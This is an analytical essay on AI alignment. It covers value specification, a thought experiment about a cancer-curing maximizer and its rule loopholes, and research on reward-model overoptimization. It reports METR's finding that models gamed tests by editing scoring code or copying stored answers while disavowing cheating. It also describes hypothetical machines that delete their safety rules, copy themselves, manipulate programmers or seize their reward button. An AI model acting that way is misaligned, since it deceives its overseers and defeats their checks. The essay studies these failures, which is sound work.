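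If the machine's score is pleasure, it compares 100 with 60 and chooses the drip. If its score is whatever the programmers meant, the drip is worth 0.05 × 100 = 5 and ordinary help is worth 0.05 × 60 + 0.95 × 80 = 79, so it chooses to help. If the programmers protest until the machine's confidence reaches 99.9%, the version that scores by pleasure still compares 100 with 60, while the other favours helping by a slightly wider margin. Both versions hold the same beliefs throughout, and neither thinks itself infallible.

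Loosemore is right about machines whose score refers to the programmers' intentions, because for them a protest is evidence about what scores well. I think most of his critics would say that his mistake is to treat a goal like a belief that a protest could show to be false. The jar plan goes against what the programmers wanted but follows the code correctly. It is also unclear why the machine would redesign itself, since changing its goal would usually score badly by the goal it already has.

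Loosemore's more interesting argument is that a separate part of the program could check the machine's plans against what the programmers said they intended. Yudkowsky had considered this and replied that a machine told to maximize the programmers' satisfaction with its code might do best by rewiring their brains. Loosemore asks why a machine that has to consult the programmers before acting would rewire them before asking. They seem to have different designs in mind, since Yudkowsky's machine has one more quantity to maximize, while Loosemore's has a condition that every action must meet first. The cancer story more directly raises the question of whether such conditions, as rules added to a goal, would work.

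Loosemore also denies that future machines will have explicit goal statements and calculations of expected utility at their core. He expects something closer to the brain, in which many weak constraints jointly settle what to do and no single one can take over. He noted that nobody had built a logical machine with general intelligence, while about seven billion human brains already existed. On architecture, he seems to have been closer to right than the people he was criticising, because today's language models store what they know in billions of numbers with no transparent meaning.

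But the seven billion people don't fit his argument well. MIRI's technical agenda, in a passage Barnett quotes, points out that people who learn that natural selection "intended" sexual pleasure to serve reproduction do not suddenly find contraceptives abhorrent. People understand natural selection fairly well but feel no obligation to it.

### What language models did to the argument

In Bensinger's order of events, people have to write the score before any machine understands them. Language models reverse this order, because their initial training on text gives them a working grasp of what people say and mean. By the time anyone tells a model to be helpful, it already has a lot of information about what "helpful" means.

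Barnett cites Bensinger's acknowledgement that he and Yudkowsky, both MIRI writers, did not foresee AI reaching the language ability of GPT-3 or GPT-4 before it matched people in general science. He also cites a 2010 exchange in which Yudkowsky applauded the remark that controlling Earth's destiny is "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". If that had been true, there would have been almost no time to use a machine's understanding of language to make it safe before it became that powerful.

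Barnett's argument is about specifying human values, which he defines as having an actual function that gives the value of any outcome in a form people can inspect. He does not claim that MIRI thought machines would fail to understand human values. Specification requires more than understanding, because a machine that understands might still lie or stay silent. In 2023 he thought GPT-4 was well on the way to supplying such a function. It gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and generally followed the instruction he intended rather than the one he literally typed. He expected that people would soon be able to ask a model that handles images and other media whether an outcome was good or bad, and get answers about as reliable as an ordinary person's.

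Barnett quotes Nate Soares, another senior figure at MIRI, to show that MIRI had expected this to be hard. Soares wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task". In a 2017 talk, he retold the scene in Disney's *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room, and called it pretty realistic as fictional depictions of AI go. Barnett doubts that near-future systems will fail dramatically at filling a cauldron. MIRI's side can fairly answer that Soares has long put the "lion's share" of the problem elsewhere, in pointing a powerful mind at any chosen target at all. Barnett grants this but maintains that people at MIRI used to describe both parts as hard.

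People also dispute how good the function has to be. Yudkowsky once proposed that a superintelligence should act on what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought longer, an idea he called coherent extrapolated volition. No language model provides that. Barnett treats the proposal as an ideal rather than the minimum for avoiding disaster, and the texts support him. The 2007 essay refers to the judgments that "you would make", and Yudkowsky later wrote that by calling alignment difficult he meant that even "please don't disassemble literally everyone" was beyond current techniques.

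Language models also seem to weaken the argument from patches. The user of the Pump has to write every rule in advance, so they have to foresee each route a rule should block. Somebody who judges plans as they come up doesn't need that foresight. A rescuer who would never think of exploding the building would still reject the idea on hearing it. A model that can be asked about each plan in turn therefore replaces the table. But a plan's description might still leave out the harm, or a search over enough plans might find one that the model wrongly approves.

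### The note of May 2024 and the reply to it

In his May 2024 note, Yudkowsky also says that *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* is about the algorithmic complexity of human values. This matters to the larger argument because it affects how much has to go into a superintelligence's goals, regardless of what it can predict.

In the discussion that followed, Barnett replied that he did not dispute the essay's literal point. But people had long used the essay to explain why alignment is hard, and it portrays the difficulty of saying exactly what one wants. Language models make that difficulty look smaller, though others may remain.

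Kolmogorov complexity makes it possible to state both positions at once. Write V for the full set of a person's judgments, M for a trained language model and K for the length of the shortest program that produces something. Then, up to a small correction,

K(V) ≤ K(M) + K(V | M)

where K(V | M) is the length of the shortest program that produces V with M already to hand. Yudkowsky's point is that K(V) is large. Barnett's is in effect that K(V | M) has become small, at least for a version of V about as good as an ordinary person's. Both can be true, since M is enormous. A library's shelf mark is only a few characters long however long the book is. Training has moved most of the complexity into M, and the part that people still have to supply may be as short as a request to judge as a decent person would.

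Yudkowsky answered that even a perfect evaluator would not reduce the complexity of what must get inside the machine, and that nobody has a way of making an AI care about a chosen thing. The evaluator must also exist physically, perhaps as a person pressing a button. A machine that experimented to find out what controls the button would discover that it could drug the person or build a robot to seize the button. Barnett thought that supervisors could keep control, because judging an output is usually easier than producing it and because they can use tools that are not agents.

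By then the two were mostly arguing about motivation. Barnett has written elsewhere that GPT-4 might conceivably be lying about its motives, or might predict human morality without caring about it. He finds these possibilities less plausible than the simpler explanation that its good behaviour in training carries over to new cases, though he adds that this doesn't show that systems smarter than people will be easy to align. GPT-4 mostly answered questions in a chat window and had few opportunities to get at the button. Later models work as agents and run code on computers that may also contain the program that scores them.

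### Models that knew what was wanted

The most direct evidence on this comes from METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). METR tests AI systems on long tasks, in this case in software development and AI research. It had tried the tasks on people and AI agents to make sure that the instructions were clear and that cheating was difficult. Models from several developers still tried to cheat, often successfully. Some modified the tests or the scoring code, while others got hold of an existing solution or the stored answer used to check their work.

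This case counts against the claim about understanding. The instructions were clear, and METR reports that the models showed awareness that users did not want this behaviour and disavowed cheating when asked about it. METR concludes that the models seemed misaligned with the user's goals, which is the claim about motivation.

These models were not literal-minded either. The genie of the stories carries out the words of the wish but defeats its purpose. A model that edits the scoring code when asked to write a fast program has not carried out even the words of the request. It has only satisfied the check used to score its work. The stories don't separate the request from the check, because the wish serves as both.

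A model that disavows cheating when asked may still cheat midway through a programming task, when it is responding to an error message instead of a question about cheating. It may fail to use what it knows about the user's wishes, or it may take them into account but give more weight to something else. If the model simply isn't using the knowledge, a reminder should fix most of the problem. Reminders and similar measures make models exploit flawed checks less often but don't eliminate the behavior, and OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, often exploited such checks even after explicit instructions not to. Both explanations probably apply to some cases, and neither requires the model to have a settled goal of its own.

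The case of the stored answer is the most informative about specification. The scorer compared the model's submission with a correct result, and the submission was correct. Like the score in Russell's version of the cancer story, the scorer did not account for how the result was produced. METR's staff were specialists who expected cheating, and they were scoring computer programs, for which success is far easier to define than for a rescue from a fire. They still left loopholes, which is evidence that writing a safe check is hard, even if Barnett is right that describing the goal in English has become easy.

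The specification failure that shaped the models' behaviour may have happened during training. METR tested models that developers had already trained, so the models probably didn't learn to cheat from its scores. Reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks substantially raises the rate at which models exploit their instructions, and such training typically relies on automatic checks of the final answer. If some tricks passed those checks, training would have rewarded them along with the honest solutions. The motivation failure METR saw would then have come from a specification failure in training, because the developers' score left something out and produced a model that could say what was missing but didn't act on it.

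It also supports Barnett's side of the argument in an odd way. If a model can recognise cheating when asked, developers could use a model to check each solution during training and withhold the reward from tricks. The score would then include much of what the automatic check lacked, and nobody would have to list the forbidden tricks. But the difficulty Yudkowsky raised about the button applies here too. The model being trained would be rewarded for whatever the judging model approves, including tricks the judging model fails to spot.

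## The cancer cure and the rules meant to make it safe

Having a second model check each solution is one way to keep a machine from reaching its goal by a route people would forbid. An older idea is to keep the goal and add rules. Alexander's *Superintelligence FAQ* tells the story of a machine that cures cancer by launching nuclear missiles, then considers adding rules and finds a way around nearly every one. If we write out the machine's choice as a search, we can tell which loopholes come from the rules and which come from assumptions about the machine.

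### A score with three columns

The table shows a score out of ten for each of Alexander's plans on the machine's three measures. The scores are invented, but they follow his description of protein folding as the route more likely to work and genetic engineering as the one that would cure more.

| Plan | Least cancer | Soonest | Most certain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch the missiles | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
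| Research protein folding | 5 | 4 | 9 | 18 |
| Research genetic engineering | 9 | 3 | 5 | 17 |

The missiles rank first in every column, so they stay in first place however the columns are weighted. A builder who thought the machine was too hasty could weight certainty ten times as heavily as speed, and it would still launch them. Weights matter only between plans that each beat the other in some column. For example, doubling the weight on the amount of cancer left puts genetic engineering ahead of protein folding by 26 to 23.

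Suppose the builders add a fourth column for people left alive, in which the missiles get 0 and both kinds of research get 10. The missiles now total 30 and the two kinds of research 28 and 27, so the machine still launches. It switches to protein folding once survival counts for more than 1.2 times as much as each of the other columns. Alexander complains that people balance thousands of considerations in everything they do, while his machine balances three. Even with a fourth, it could get full marks for survival by locking up every smoker.

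### Adding the rules one at a time

Alexander's rules forbid particular conduct but leave the columns as they are. The first rule is to cure cancer without killing anybody. In his example, a machine that obeys this rule and works on medicines has a 50% chance of finding a cure within five years, while one that deletes the rule from its program and launches the missiles has a 100% chance of a cure today. If the programmers forbid it to reprogram itself, it installs a copy of itself without the rule on another supercomputer. If they forbid that too, it might release a deadly virus, on the argument that the virus, not the machine, does the killing. Finally, the programmer asks the machine to cure cancer in the way he or she would want, and the machine manipulates the programmer into wanting the launch.

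The totals here are again invented. Each loophole loses a point or more because it takes a little longer or might fail.

| Rules in force | Plan that comes top | Total |
|---|---|---|
| None | Launch the missiles | 30 |
| Kill nobody | Delete the rule, then launch | 29 |
| Also, do not reprogram yourself | Install a copy without the rule, which launches | 28 |
| Also, do not make such a copy | Release a virus and blame the virus | 26 |
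| Also, do it the way I want | Manipulate the programmer into wanting the launch | 25 |

The best medical plan still scores 18 points as rules are added. When the user forbids a bad route, the Outcome Pump may shift to a common, harmless one, but a maximizer moves to the plan with the next-highest total, however strange it is. The maximizer therefore chooses the medical plan only after the rules have removed every plan that scores above 18, and the builders have to find all of those plans before they switch the machine on.

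Two of these loopholes depend on the point in the search at which the program applies the rule, which Alexander leaves open. If the program checks each action just before carrying it out, it can delete the rule, because the deletion itself kills nobody, and then launch unchecked. If it checks whole plans before choosing one, it rejects "delete the rule, then launch" as well as the plain launch, because the machine kills everyone in both. Builders could avoid this loophole by having the program check whole plans, as long as the machine predicts their results accurately. The copy is harder to rule out because a different machine does the killing, so the rule has to specify whether it counts deaths that a plan causes through somebody else.

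The remaining difficulty is how to word the rule. Alexander points out that a human judge would convict the person who released the virus, because judges read the law with common sense. A stricter rule against causing any human to die would forbid releasing the virus, but it would also forbid the cure, because among a million people the cure saves, one will go on to murder someone. A rule that forbids the virus but allows the cure would need something like the judge's common sense.

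### Asking for what the programmer wants

The last rule in the table, unlike the others, makes a person's wishes part of what counts as success. Alexander objects that changing somebody's mind, by persuasion or if necessary by brain surgery, is almost always easier than curing cancer. This is close to Yudkowsky's point about a machine that rewires its programmers' brains to satisfy them.

Alexander is less sure about a version that refers to what people want now, with their brains unaltered, and answers "Maybe" when he asks whether it would work. He still worries that it might contain a flaw too subtle for any human to notice, and that programmers would have to turn it into code without being able to test it safely. If it did work, whoever gave the orders would have enormous power.

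Russell proposed something close to this in *Human Compatible*, and Alexander discussed it in his review of the book on Slate Star Codex. Russell's machine tries to satisfy its owner's wants, which it can only estimate, and it treats commands as evidence of them. A robot that earns reward whenever its owner says "thank you" might eventually extract the words at gunpoint. Russell's robot would treat the words as evidence that it had done well, and a forced "thank you" is not evidence of that. By the same reasoning, if a machine manipulated a programmer into wanting nuclear war, the new wish would be evidence of the manipulation more than of what the programmer had wanted before. This works only if the machine's goal refers to the earlier wish. If it refers to whatever the programmer wants at the time, the machine again has an incentive to manipulate.

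The machine also has to start with some idea of what people might want. In an example from the book, a robot has excellent evidence that its owner values paperclips at 80 cents, but she values them at 80 cents on weekends and 12 cents on weekdays. If the robot never allowed for this possibility, it can't learn it, but if it allowed for every possibility, it would learn only what she wanted at one minute. Russell said at the time that no working system solved this problem.

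### Plans that people never consider

All of this assumes that launching the missiles is already on the list of candidates, and that the machine scores it the same way it would score a research programme. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky explains why a rescuer would never think of blowing up the building: "you don't even consider the plans that you assign extreme negative values." People who search this way rarely choose such a plan.

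Taken literally, the remark is puzzling, since nobody can assign a value to a plan without considering it. It probably means that a person's values and habits affect which plans come to mind. An oncologist thinks of drugs, radiotherapy and surgery because of years of training and because colleagues have tried such treatments before. The oncologist then only has to choose among options that are mostly decent.

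A system with the same list would propose research on protein folding, even if it scored plans in the same three columns that led to the missiles. Language models may have something like this list. According to a summary of Quintin Pope's *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, he expects AI systems to occupy a small corner of the space of possible minds, as humans do, partly because developers train them mostly on human writing. Current models often produce conventional plans when asked for one. It is less clear how far the resemblance holds after further training that rewards whatever works.

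A human-like list can still include unethical plans. Doctors have run experiments on people who never consented, and the missile plan has been on the web since 2016, so it may well be in the training data of many language models. It would appear there as an example of an atrocity, which should make a model unlikely to propose it, though still able to.

The risk then depends heavily on how many plans the system generates. Suppose it proposes launching the missiles once in a million attempts. If it generates a hundred plans and picks the one with the highest total, the chance of a launch is about 0.01%. If it generates ten million, a plan to launch the missiles will almost certainly be among them, and the system will pick it because it has the highest total. A builder can keep the search small, but a small search may not find a cure.

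### The plan oracle

Raymond Arnold gives a stronger reason to distrust the human-like list in *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a forum post that paraphrases a conversation with the alignment researcher John Wentworth. People have proposed ordinary plans for curing cancer for decades without curing it. To do better, a machine has to find a plan that most people wouldn't propose, and the question is what such plans tend to look like.

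Wentworth answers by imagining a list of every possible plan for curing cancer, ranked by how likely each is to work, with no agent choosing between them. Most possible plans fail. Most of those that succeed involve gathering resources and reasoning backwards from a goal, because this is a fairly simple and effective way to get hard things done. Most ways of gathering resources conflict with human values, because those values are complicated and a plan has to meet many conditions to respect them.

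On this view, it matters little whether the machine itself wants anything. Even if an oracle, a system that only answers questions, were honest and easy to understand, its best plan for curing cancer might be to build something that seizes power. Arnold imagines an optimistic researcher who proposes to read the plans and reject the bad ones. He replies that the researcher might not recognise a bad plan, and might have to read a great many before finding a good one.

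Commenters disagreed about how much that second problem matters. One compared a world in which 1% of plans are good with one in which 0.00000001% are. Finding a good plan takes about 7 bits of selection in the first world and about 33 in the second, which the commenter did not consider a difference in kind. Developers could train a network to imitate a person's verdicts and then use it to find good plans. A critic replied that if judging a plan takes ten hours, a person would need about 100,000 years to reach the first good one. The critic used odds of one in 100 million, but 0.00000001% is one in ten billion, so the wait would be about 11 million years.

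The first commenter replied that a system can learn before it ever succeeds, because a judge can compare two failures and say which is closer. Researchers had taught a simulated figure to do a backflip this way. The commenter guessed that a really hard task might need between 1,000 and 100,000 bits, but doubted that a method that could supply 100 would meet a fundamental obstacle to supplying more. The critic thought that some problems give no sign of which failure is closer, such as reversing a hash function, which is designed to be easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse. It isn't obvious whether a cancer plan is more like the backflip or the hash function, and selecting this hard might only turn up plans that look good to the judge, the danger described in *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search*.

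The weakest step in Wentworth's argument is using the number of plans of each kind to predict what an oracle would say. That works only if the oracle is equally likely to pick any plan that works, and an oracle trained on human writing is not. Suppose one attempt in a billion produces a decent plan that works, and one in a trillion produces a ruthless plan that works. Selecting only for success then gives a decent plan 99.9% of the time, although far more of the possible working plans may be ruthless. If the rates are reversed, it gives a ruthless plan 99.9% of the time. Nobody knows these rates for cancer, so the argument gives a reason for worry but does not show that the worst case is likely.

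Nate Soares raises a different difficulty in the comments. The world is too large and unpredictable for anyone to write a complete plan in advance. If a research programme consists of 20 experiments in a row, each with ten possible results, a full plan needs instructions for 10²⁰ sequences of results. A scientist avoids this by waiting for each result and thinking about it. A short plan therefore has to include a step like "do some science and digest the actual results," and somebody or something has to do the digesting. Soares concludes that an oracle will fail to find a plan, run out of time or memory, recommend running a reasoning system, or ask for observations and suggest one step at a time. The recommended system would have to be safe, and so would an oracle that directs the work step by step. He allows that cancer might be an exception, if an enormous amount of fast trial and error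 could cure it.

### Chess and harder tasks

Richard Ngo, whose published discussions with Yudkowsky had prompted the post, objected that the argument proves too much. He suggested replacing "cure cancer" with other tasks, from beating a grandmaster at chess and writing a poem as good as Shakespeare's to founding a billion-dollar company and taking over the galaxy. The same reasoning would apply to each task, yet it fails for chess, because chess programs beat grandmasters without seizing power. Ngo was willing to suppose that it works for taking over the galaxy, but he asked what makes curing cancer one of the dangerous tasks.

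The replies mostly pointed out that a chess program considers only chess moves, whereas a system with more options would have other ways to win. One commenter imagined an oracle that advises asking the grandmaster about his trip to Madrid, so that he realises someone knows about his affair and loses as gracefully as he can. Another noted that a person who had to win at chess would buy a copy of Stockfish, a very strong chess program, instead of learning the game.

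Ngo agreed that a highly agentic system, one that pursues goals on its own initiative over many steps, would behave badly when given almost any task. But he thought this was weak evidence about how agentic the first system able to do a particular task has to be. More agentic systems might do a task better, but a less agentic one might still do it very well, so selecting for very good performance needn't produce a power-seeker. He hoped for systems that are much better at science than at taking over the world. He argued that people evolved under strong selection for agency but are badly optimised for many kinds of abstract thinking, which is why chess programs beat them so easily. He therefore expected that a much less agentic machine could outdo them at a range of intellectual tasks. He accepted that this distinction would stop helping at some level of general ability.

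A commenter also questioned the assumption that a planner's goal stays fixed. People who set out to get a new job often want something different by the end of the search, and some people become vegan at 31. The commenter suggested this is partly why people, who are very good at searching, do less damage than the theory predicts. An argument about an oracle that answers a fixed question might not apply to a system whose goals change as people respond to it.

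AlphaFold is a partial answer to Ngo's question. Made by Google's AI company DeepMind, it predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and in 2021 DeepMind released predictions for every protein in the human body. It chooses only among protein shapes, so, like a chess program, it can't propose a missile launch. But according to Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon*, predicting protein shapes was one of biology's most tractable problems. DeepMind had a huge, clean set of known structures to train on, it knew exactly what the output should be, and scientists already had ways to check the answers. Nobody has an equivalent for cancer, which is more than 200 diseases. Narrow tools like AlphaFold can help with parts of the work, and Ngo and his critics disagree about what it would take to do the rest.

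### The time that trials take

The stories assume that a sufficiently clever machine could cure cancer if it chose to. Emilia Javorsky, a physician at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technology, challenges this assumption in *AI vs Cancer* (Javorsky, 2026), an essay also released as a podcast episode. In *What AI Companies Get Wrong About Curing Cancer*, the institute's conversation about the essay, she argues that biology's complexity, poor data and bad incentives limit progress more than a lack of intelligence does.

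She told the Center for Humane Technology, which campaigns on the social effects of technology, that there are already more scientists than there is money for their experiments. She also said that biology, unlike physics, has no first principles for a machine to reason from. By some estimates, the time it takes medical knowledge to double has fallen from 50 years in the 1950s to 73 days, while the number of approved treatments has stayed flat. These figures are weak evidence about superintelligence, because having more papers doesn't mean having better judgment about which experiment to run, but they do show that producing more knowledge hasn't been enough to get more treatments approved.

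Transformer describes what makes the research slow. Finding out whether a treatment keeps people in remission for five years takes five years. Measuring what is in a cell kills it, so nobody can watch the cells in a biopsy evolve. Believers in superintelligence reply that it would design better experiments, need fewer measurements and find patterns in old data. The article accepts that more intelligence would help with much of this, but argues that no machine can simulate the course of a disease that nobody has fully recorded in a living body.

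Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has speculated that trials might take about a year once AI designs better drugs. Teslo disagrees in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*. Transformer reports her point that a drug's higher chance of working doesn't make it quicker to prove that it works. Earlier evidence that a drug is working, such as a reliable blood marker, could shorten trials, and AI might help find such markers. But the data needed to find them would have to come from trials running at today's speed.

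The search is limited by the model that predicts what each plan leads to. An interview with Mahajan in *AI After Drug Development* opens with the related claim that thinking up drug candidates isn't the bottleneck. If nobody can tell what a drug will do without giving it to people and waiting, even a superintelligence has to give its medical plans a lower score for speed. Lowering that score to 1 brings both research plans to 15 points and leaves the missiles at 30. The objection therefore makes a quick cure much less believable, but it gives no reason to expect the machine to choose medicine, since killing the patients doesn't depend on clinical trials.

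A shortage of experiments fits Russell's version of the story surprisingly well, because it would make giving everyone tumours attractive. More subjects would make the results more precise and let the system test more drugs at once. But confirming five years of remission would still take five years, so even this plan would be slower than the story suggests.

Physical obstacles could make the missile plan fail too. Alexander gives it full marks for certainty, but a nuclear war might leave survivors, and fallout causes cancer. If a launch killed nearly everyone, the survivors could have more cancer than before and no laboratories to treat it. A machine that predicted this was likely would have to score the missiles lower on Alexander's own three measures, and would do better to look for a more reliable way to kill everyone or return to medicine.

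## Choosing hard by an imperfect score

If a nuclear war would leave its survivors with more cancer than before, Alexander's machine picked the missile plan because it had overrated that plan. Any system that compares many plans is prone to this mistake. A plan can come top because it is good or because the scorer overestimates it, and a longer list contains both better plans and bigger overestimates. On average, the winning plan is worse than its score suggests, an effect decision theorists call the optimizer's curse. How much this matters depends on the kind of error the scorer makes.

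### Ordinary errors and rare, total ones

Suppose the true values of plans follow a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each plan's score is its true value plus an independent error from the same distribution, and the search picks the highest-scoring of N plans. Because true value and error have the same distribution, each makes up half of the winner's score on average. The highest-scoring of 100 plans scores about 3.5 and has a true value of about 1.8. The highest-scoring of a million scores about 6.9 and has a true value of about 3.4. As N grows, the winner's true value falls further below its score, but it also rises, so searching more plans still helps.

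The general rule for a plan with score s, when both averages are 0, is

expected true value = s × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(E))

where V is the true value, E the error and Var the variance. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove it for normal errors and show that it holds approximately for very small errors of any shape. If the errors had four times the variance of the true values, only a fifth of the winner's score would be real, but the best of a million would still be worth about 2.2. Multiplying every score by a half or a fifth would remove the disappointment. It would not change the choice, since the ranking stays the same.

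Now suppose that one plan in 10,000 also fools the scorer and gets top marks regardless of its actual value. The chance that N plans include at least one of these is 1 − 0.9999^N. The last column of the table assumes that a fooling plan is worth 0, the same as an average plan.

| Plans compared | Winner's true value, ordinary errors only | Chance of meeting a fooling plan | Winner's true value, both kinds of error |
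|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 0.1% | 1.09 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 1.0% | 1.76 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 9.5% | 2.07 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | 63% | 1.00 |
| 100,000 | 3.10 | over 99.9% | 0.00 |

The true value rises until the scorer compares about 1,000 plans and then falls to zero. If a plan that fooled the scorer had a true value of −100, the best number of plans to compare would be only about 30. Someone who tested the scorer on 1,000 plans would have a 90% chance of finding nothing wrong. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems in the theory of agents, likewise notes that some failures do not show up in testing until the selection is powerful enough to find them.

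A bad plan can cause this pattern even if it scores only slightly higher than a good one. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible answers. Two are common, each appearing 49% of the time. One has a true quality of 0.9 and scores 0.62, and the other has a true quality of 0.6 and scores 0.48. The third appears 2% of the time and has a true quality of only 0.4, but it scores 0.64. In ordinary use the score looks informative, since the better of the two common answers scores higher. A single answer has an average quality of 0.74. Picking the highest-scoring of four answers raises the average to 0.84, but picking the highest-scoring of 100 lowers it to 0.47, because a sample that large usually includes the rare answer.

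Mild selection isn't always safe either. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) compares two flawed scorers on the same small set of outputs. The first overrates rare, poor outputs, and selection raises the average true reward from 0.31 to about 0.68 before lowering it towards 0.10. The second overrates an output that is already common, and the true reward falls from the start.

### Searching for whatever the judge rates highest

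A search over every possible plan will include all the plans that fool its scorer, however rare they are. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, based an argument on this in two 2022 essays, the first written with Garrett Baker. He criticised designs in which one part of a system, the actor, proposes plans and another, the grader, rates them, with the actor aiming only for a high rating. If the designers want diamonds, the grader might estimate how many diamonds each plan would produce. But the actor seeks high estimates, which in effect sets it against the grader, and a sequence of actions that confuses the grader into returning an enormous number beats any diamond mine.

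Turner illustrates this with two versions of a boy whose mother wants him to take school seriously. One wants above all to do what his mother would rate as working hard and behaving well, while the other cares about working hard and behaving well. They act alike at first. But the mother has a crush on the gym teacher and unknowingly gives better marks to plans that involve being near the teacher, so the first boy starts to drift towards the gym. Once he is clever enough to study his own model of his mother's judgment, he finds that a strange pattern of scribbles on a blackboard makes the model return a rating of 10 million instead of the usual 8 or 9. The second boy also makes mistakes, but he has no reason to look for plans that would fool him.

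Turner's objection differs from Yudkowsky's argument about wishes, which attributes the difficulty to the complexity of human values. Turner thinks a grader would fail just as surely if the goal were to plant flowers or move a single strawberry, and he takes this as a sign that the design is at fault. He was about 95% confident that nobody would train a grader that was secure against an actor of similar intelligence. He therefore recommended giving up on agents motivated by ratings, and on treating the best of all possible plans as the ideal of rational choice. A sensible agent also decides what to think about next, and wouldn't spend time imagining plans designed to deceive it. A person who thinks of five ways to spend the day with his brother and picks the one that sounds most fun is using a rating to choose, but a high rating isn't his goal.

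Turner limits the argument to how a finished system makes decisions. Developers can reward a system during training without producing one that seeks high rewards, because the rewards shape its habits, and those habits may lead it to seek diamonds instead.

One of his critics replied that strong selection goes wrong whenever it is off target. An actor might trick its grader, but training might also give a system with values of its own slightly different values from the ones people meant. Showing that the first danger is serious doesn't settle which design is safer. Turner answered that a perfect actor paired with a grader that truly cares about diamonds still wouldn't make diamonds, while a system that truly valued diamonds would. This is a fair point about the two designs when each works as planned, but it leaves open how likely the second is to work as planned.

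Another critic thought that Turner had only hidden the conflict, because the system itself decides which plans count as tricks, and what looks like a trick to its programmers may look to the system like a clever idea. A third gave the example of the hard-working boy reading some popular neuroscience, concluding that surgery would make him less distractible and asking a friend to operate. Turner agreed that this could happen, but claimed only that the boy would not be searching for such errors on purpose. Critics also worried that a system that searches all plans would outcompete one that doesn't. Turner thought the opposite, because a system that searches all plans has to spend effort defending its grader against its own search.

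The arithmetic in the table supports part of what each side says. It doesn't depend on motives, so a well-meaning agent that honestly compared 100,000 plans with the same flawed scorer would come across a plan that fooled it just as surely. Habits that seldom bring such plans to mind, like the oncologist's training, could protect the agent. One commenter suggested that an agent might keep such plans rare by asking what would happen if it used a given method to generate plans, as well as what would happen if it carried out a given plan, and dropping any method that would predictably turn up plans that fool it. Turner's argument works well against a search over all plans. How much it reassures us about a particular system depends on how often that system's own suggestions exploit its weak points, which has to be measured.

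### Measurements of the rise and fall

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI made the first careful measurements in 2022. Collecting enough human judgments would have cost too much, so they used a fixed reward model with 6 billion parameters, called the gold model, in place of people. It picked the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, and they trained proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters to predict its choices. They then optimised a language model's answers against a proxy, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. They checked the results with the gold model.

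With both methods the proxy score kept climbing, while the gold score rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score R follows these curves:

- Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α reflects how quickly optimisation raises the gold score at first, and β how quickly errors reduce the gain. On the first curve, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at d = α/β, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. On the second, the gain is gone at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak. The researchers chose the best-of-n curve using values of n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

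One published example uses the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 answers was a sponge, which the gold model scored highly. The best of 100 was a rambling description of a tornado, which scored much higher with the proxy and much lower with the gold model. The best of 30,000 was a pothole, which the gold model scored above the sponge. The smooth curves appear only when results are averaged over many questions.

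Ordinary independent errors can't explain the fall, because with those alone the true value never stops rising. Gao and colleagues therefore attributed most of it to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. If longer answers were usually better in its training data, for instance, the proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. Proxies that were larger or trained on more data held up better. A KL penalty did not improve the gold score reached at a given divergence, and had much the same effect as stopping early. Gao and colleagues also warned that their models were too weak to manipulate a scorer deliberately and that the curves might not hold for stronger ones. That warning matters now that models that knowingly game their tests, like those METR studied, have become more common.

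*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve from reinforcement learning also fitted methods that train directly on people's preferences, with no separate reward model. Correcting for the length of answers did not eliminate overoptimization and may have made it worse.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They wanted to know how much preference data it takes to support a given amount of optimisation. Each proxy learned from between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and then picked the best of up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 prompts. For normally distributed rewards with standard deviation σ, they proved that

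gain in true reward ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where K is the KL divergence from the starting model, M the number of comparisons and p the share of responses in the data that are relevant to a given prompt. Whichever of the two terms is smaller sets the limit. Once K is larger than about log(pM), further optimisation can add little true value and mostly exploits the proxy's errors. Data also buys improvement very slowly. With p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling by only about 37%. In the experiments, the highest gold score grew roughly with the square root of log M, as the theory predicts, although for the smallest proxy a plain log M fitted almost equally well. No people took part, so the results show how well a small model can learn a larger model's tastes.

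That bound assumes normally distributed rewards. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that it can fail when the scorer's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. (Goodhart's law says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) Suppose the chance that an error exceeds x is 1/x², so that an error above a million occurs once in a trillion answers. A model that raised this to once in 10,000 answers would increase its average score by about 200. Its KL divergence from the starting model would be only about 0.002, because the other 9,999 answers in 10,000 would be just as before. Under normal errors, the same divergence could raise the average by no more than 0.06 standard deviations. A KL penalty therefore hardly restrains a model whose scorer makes heavy-tailed errors,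 and the model can earn an enormous score without giving better answers than before training.

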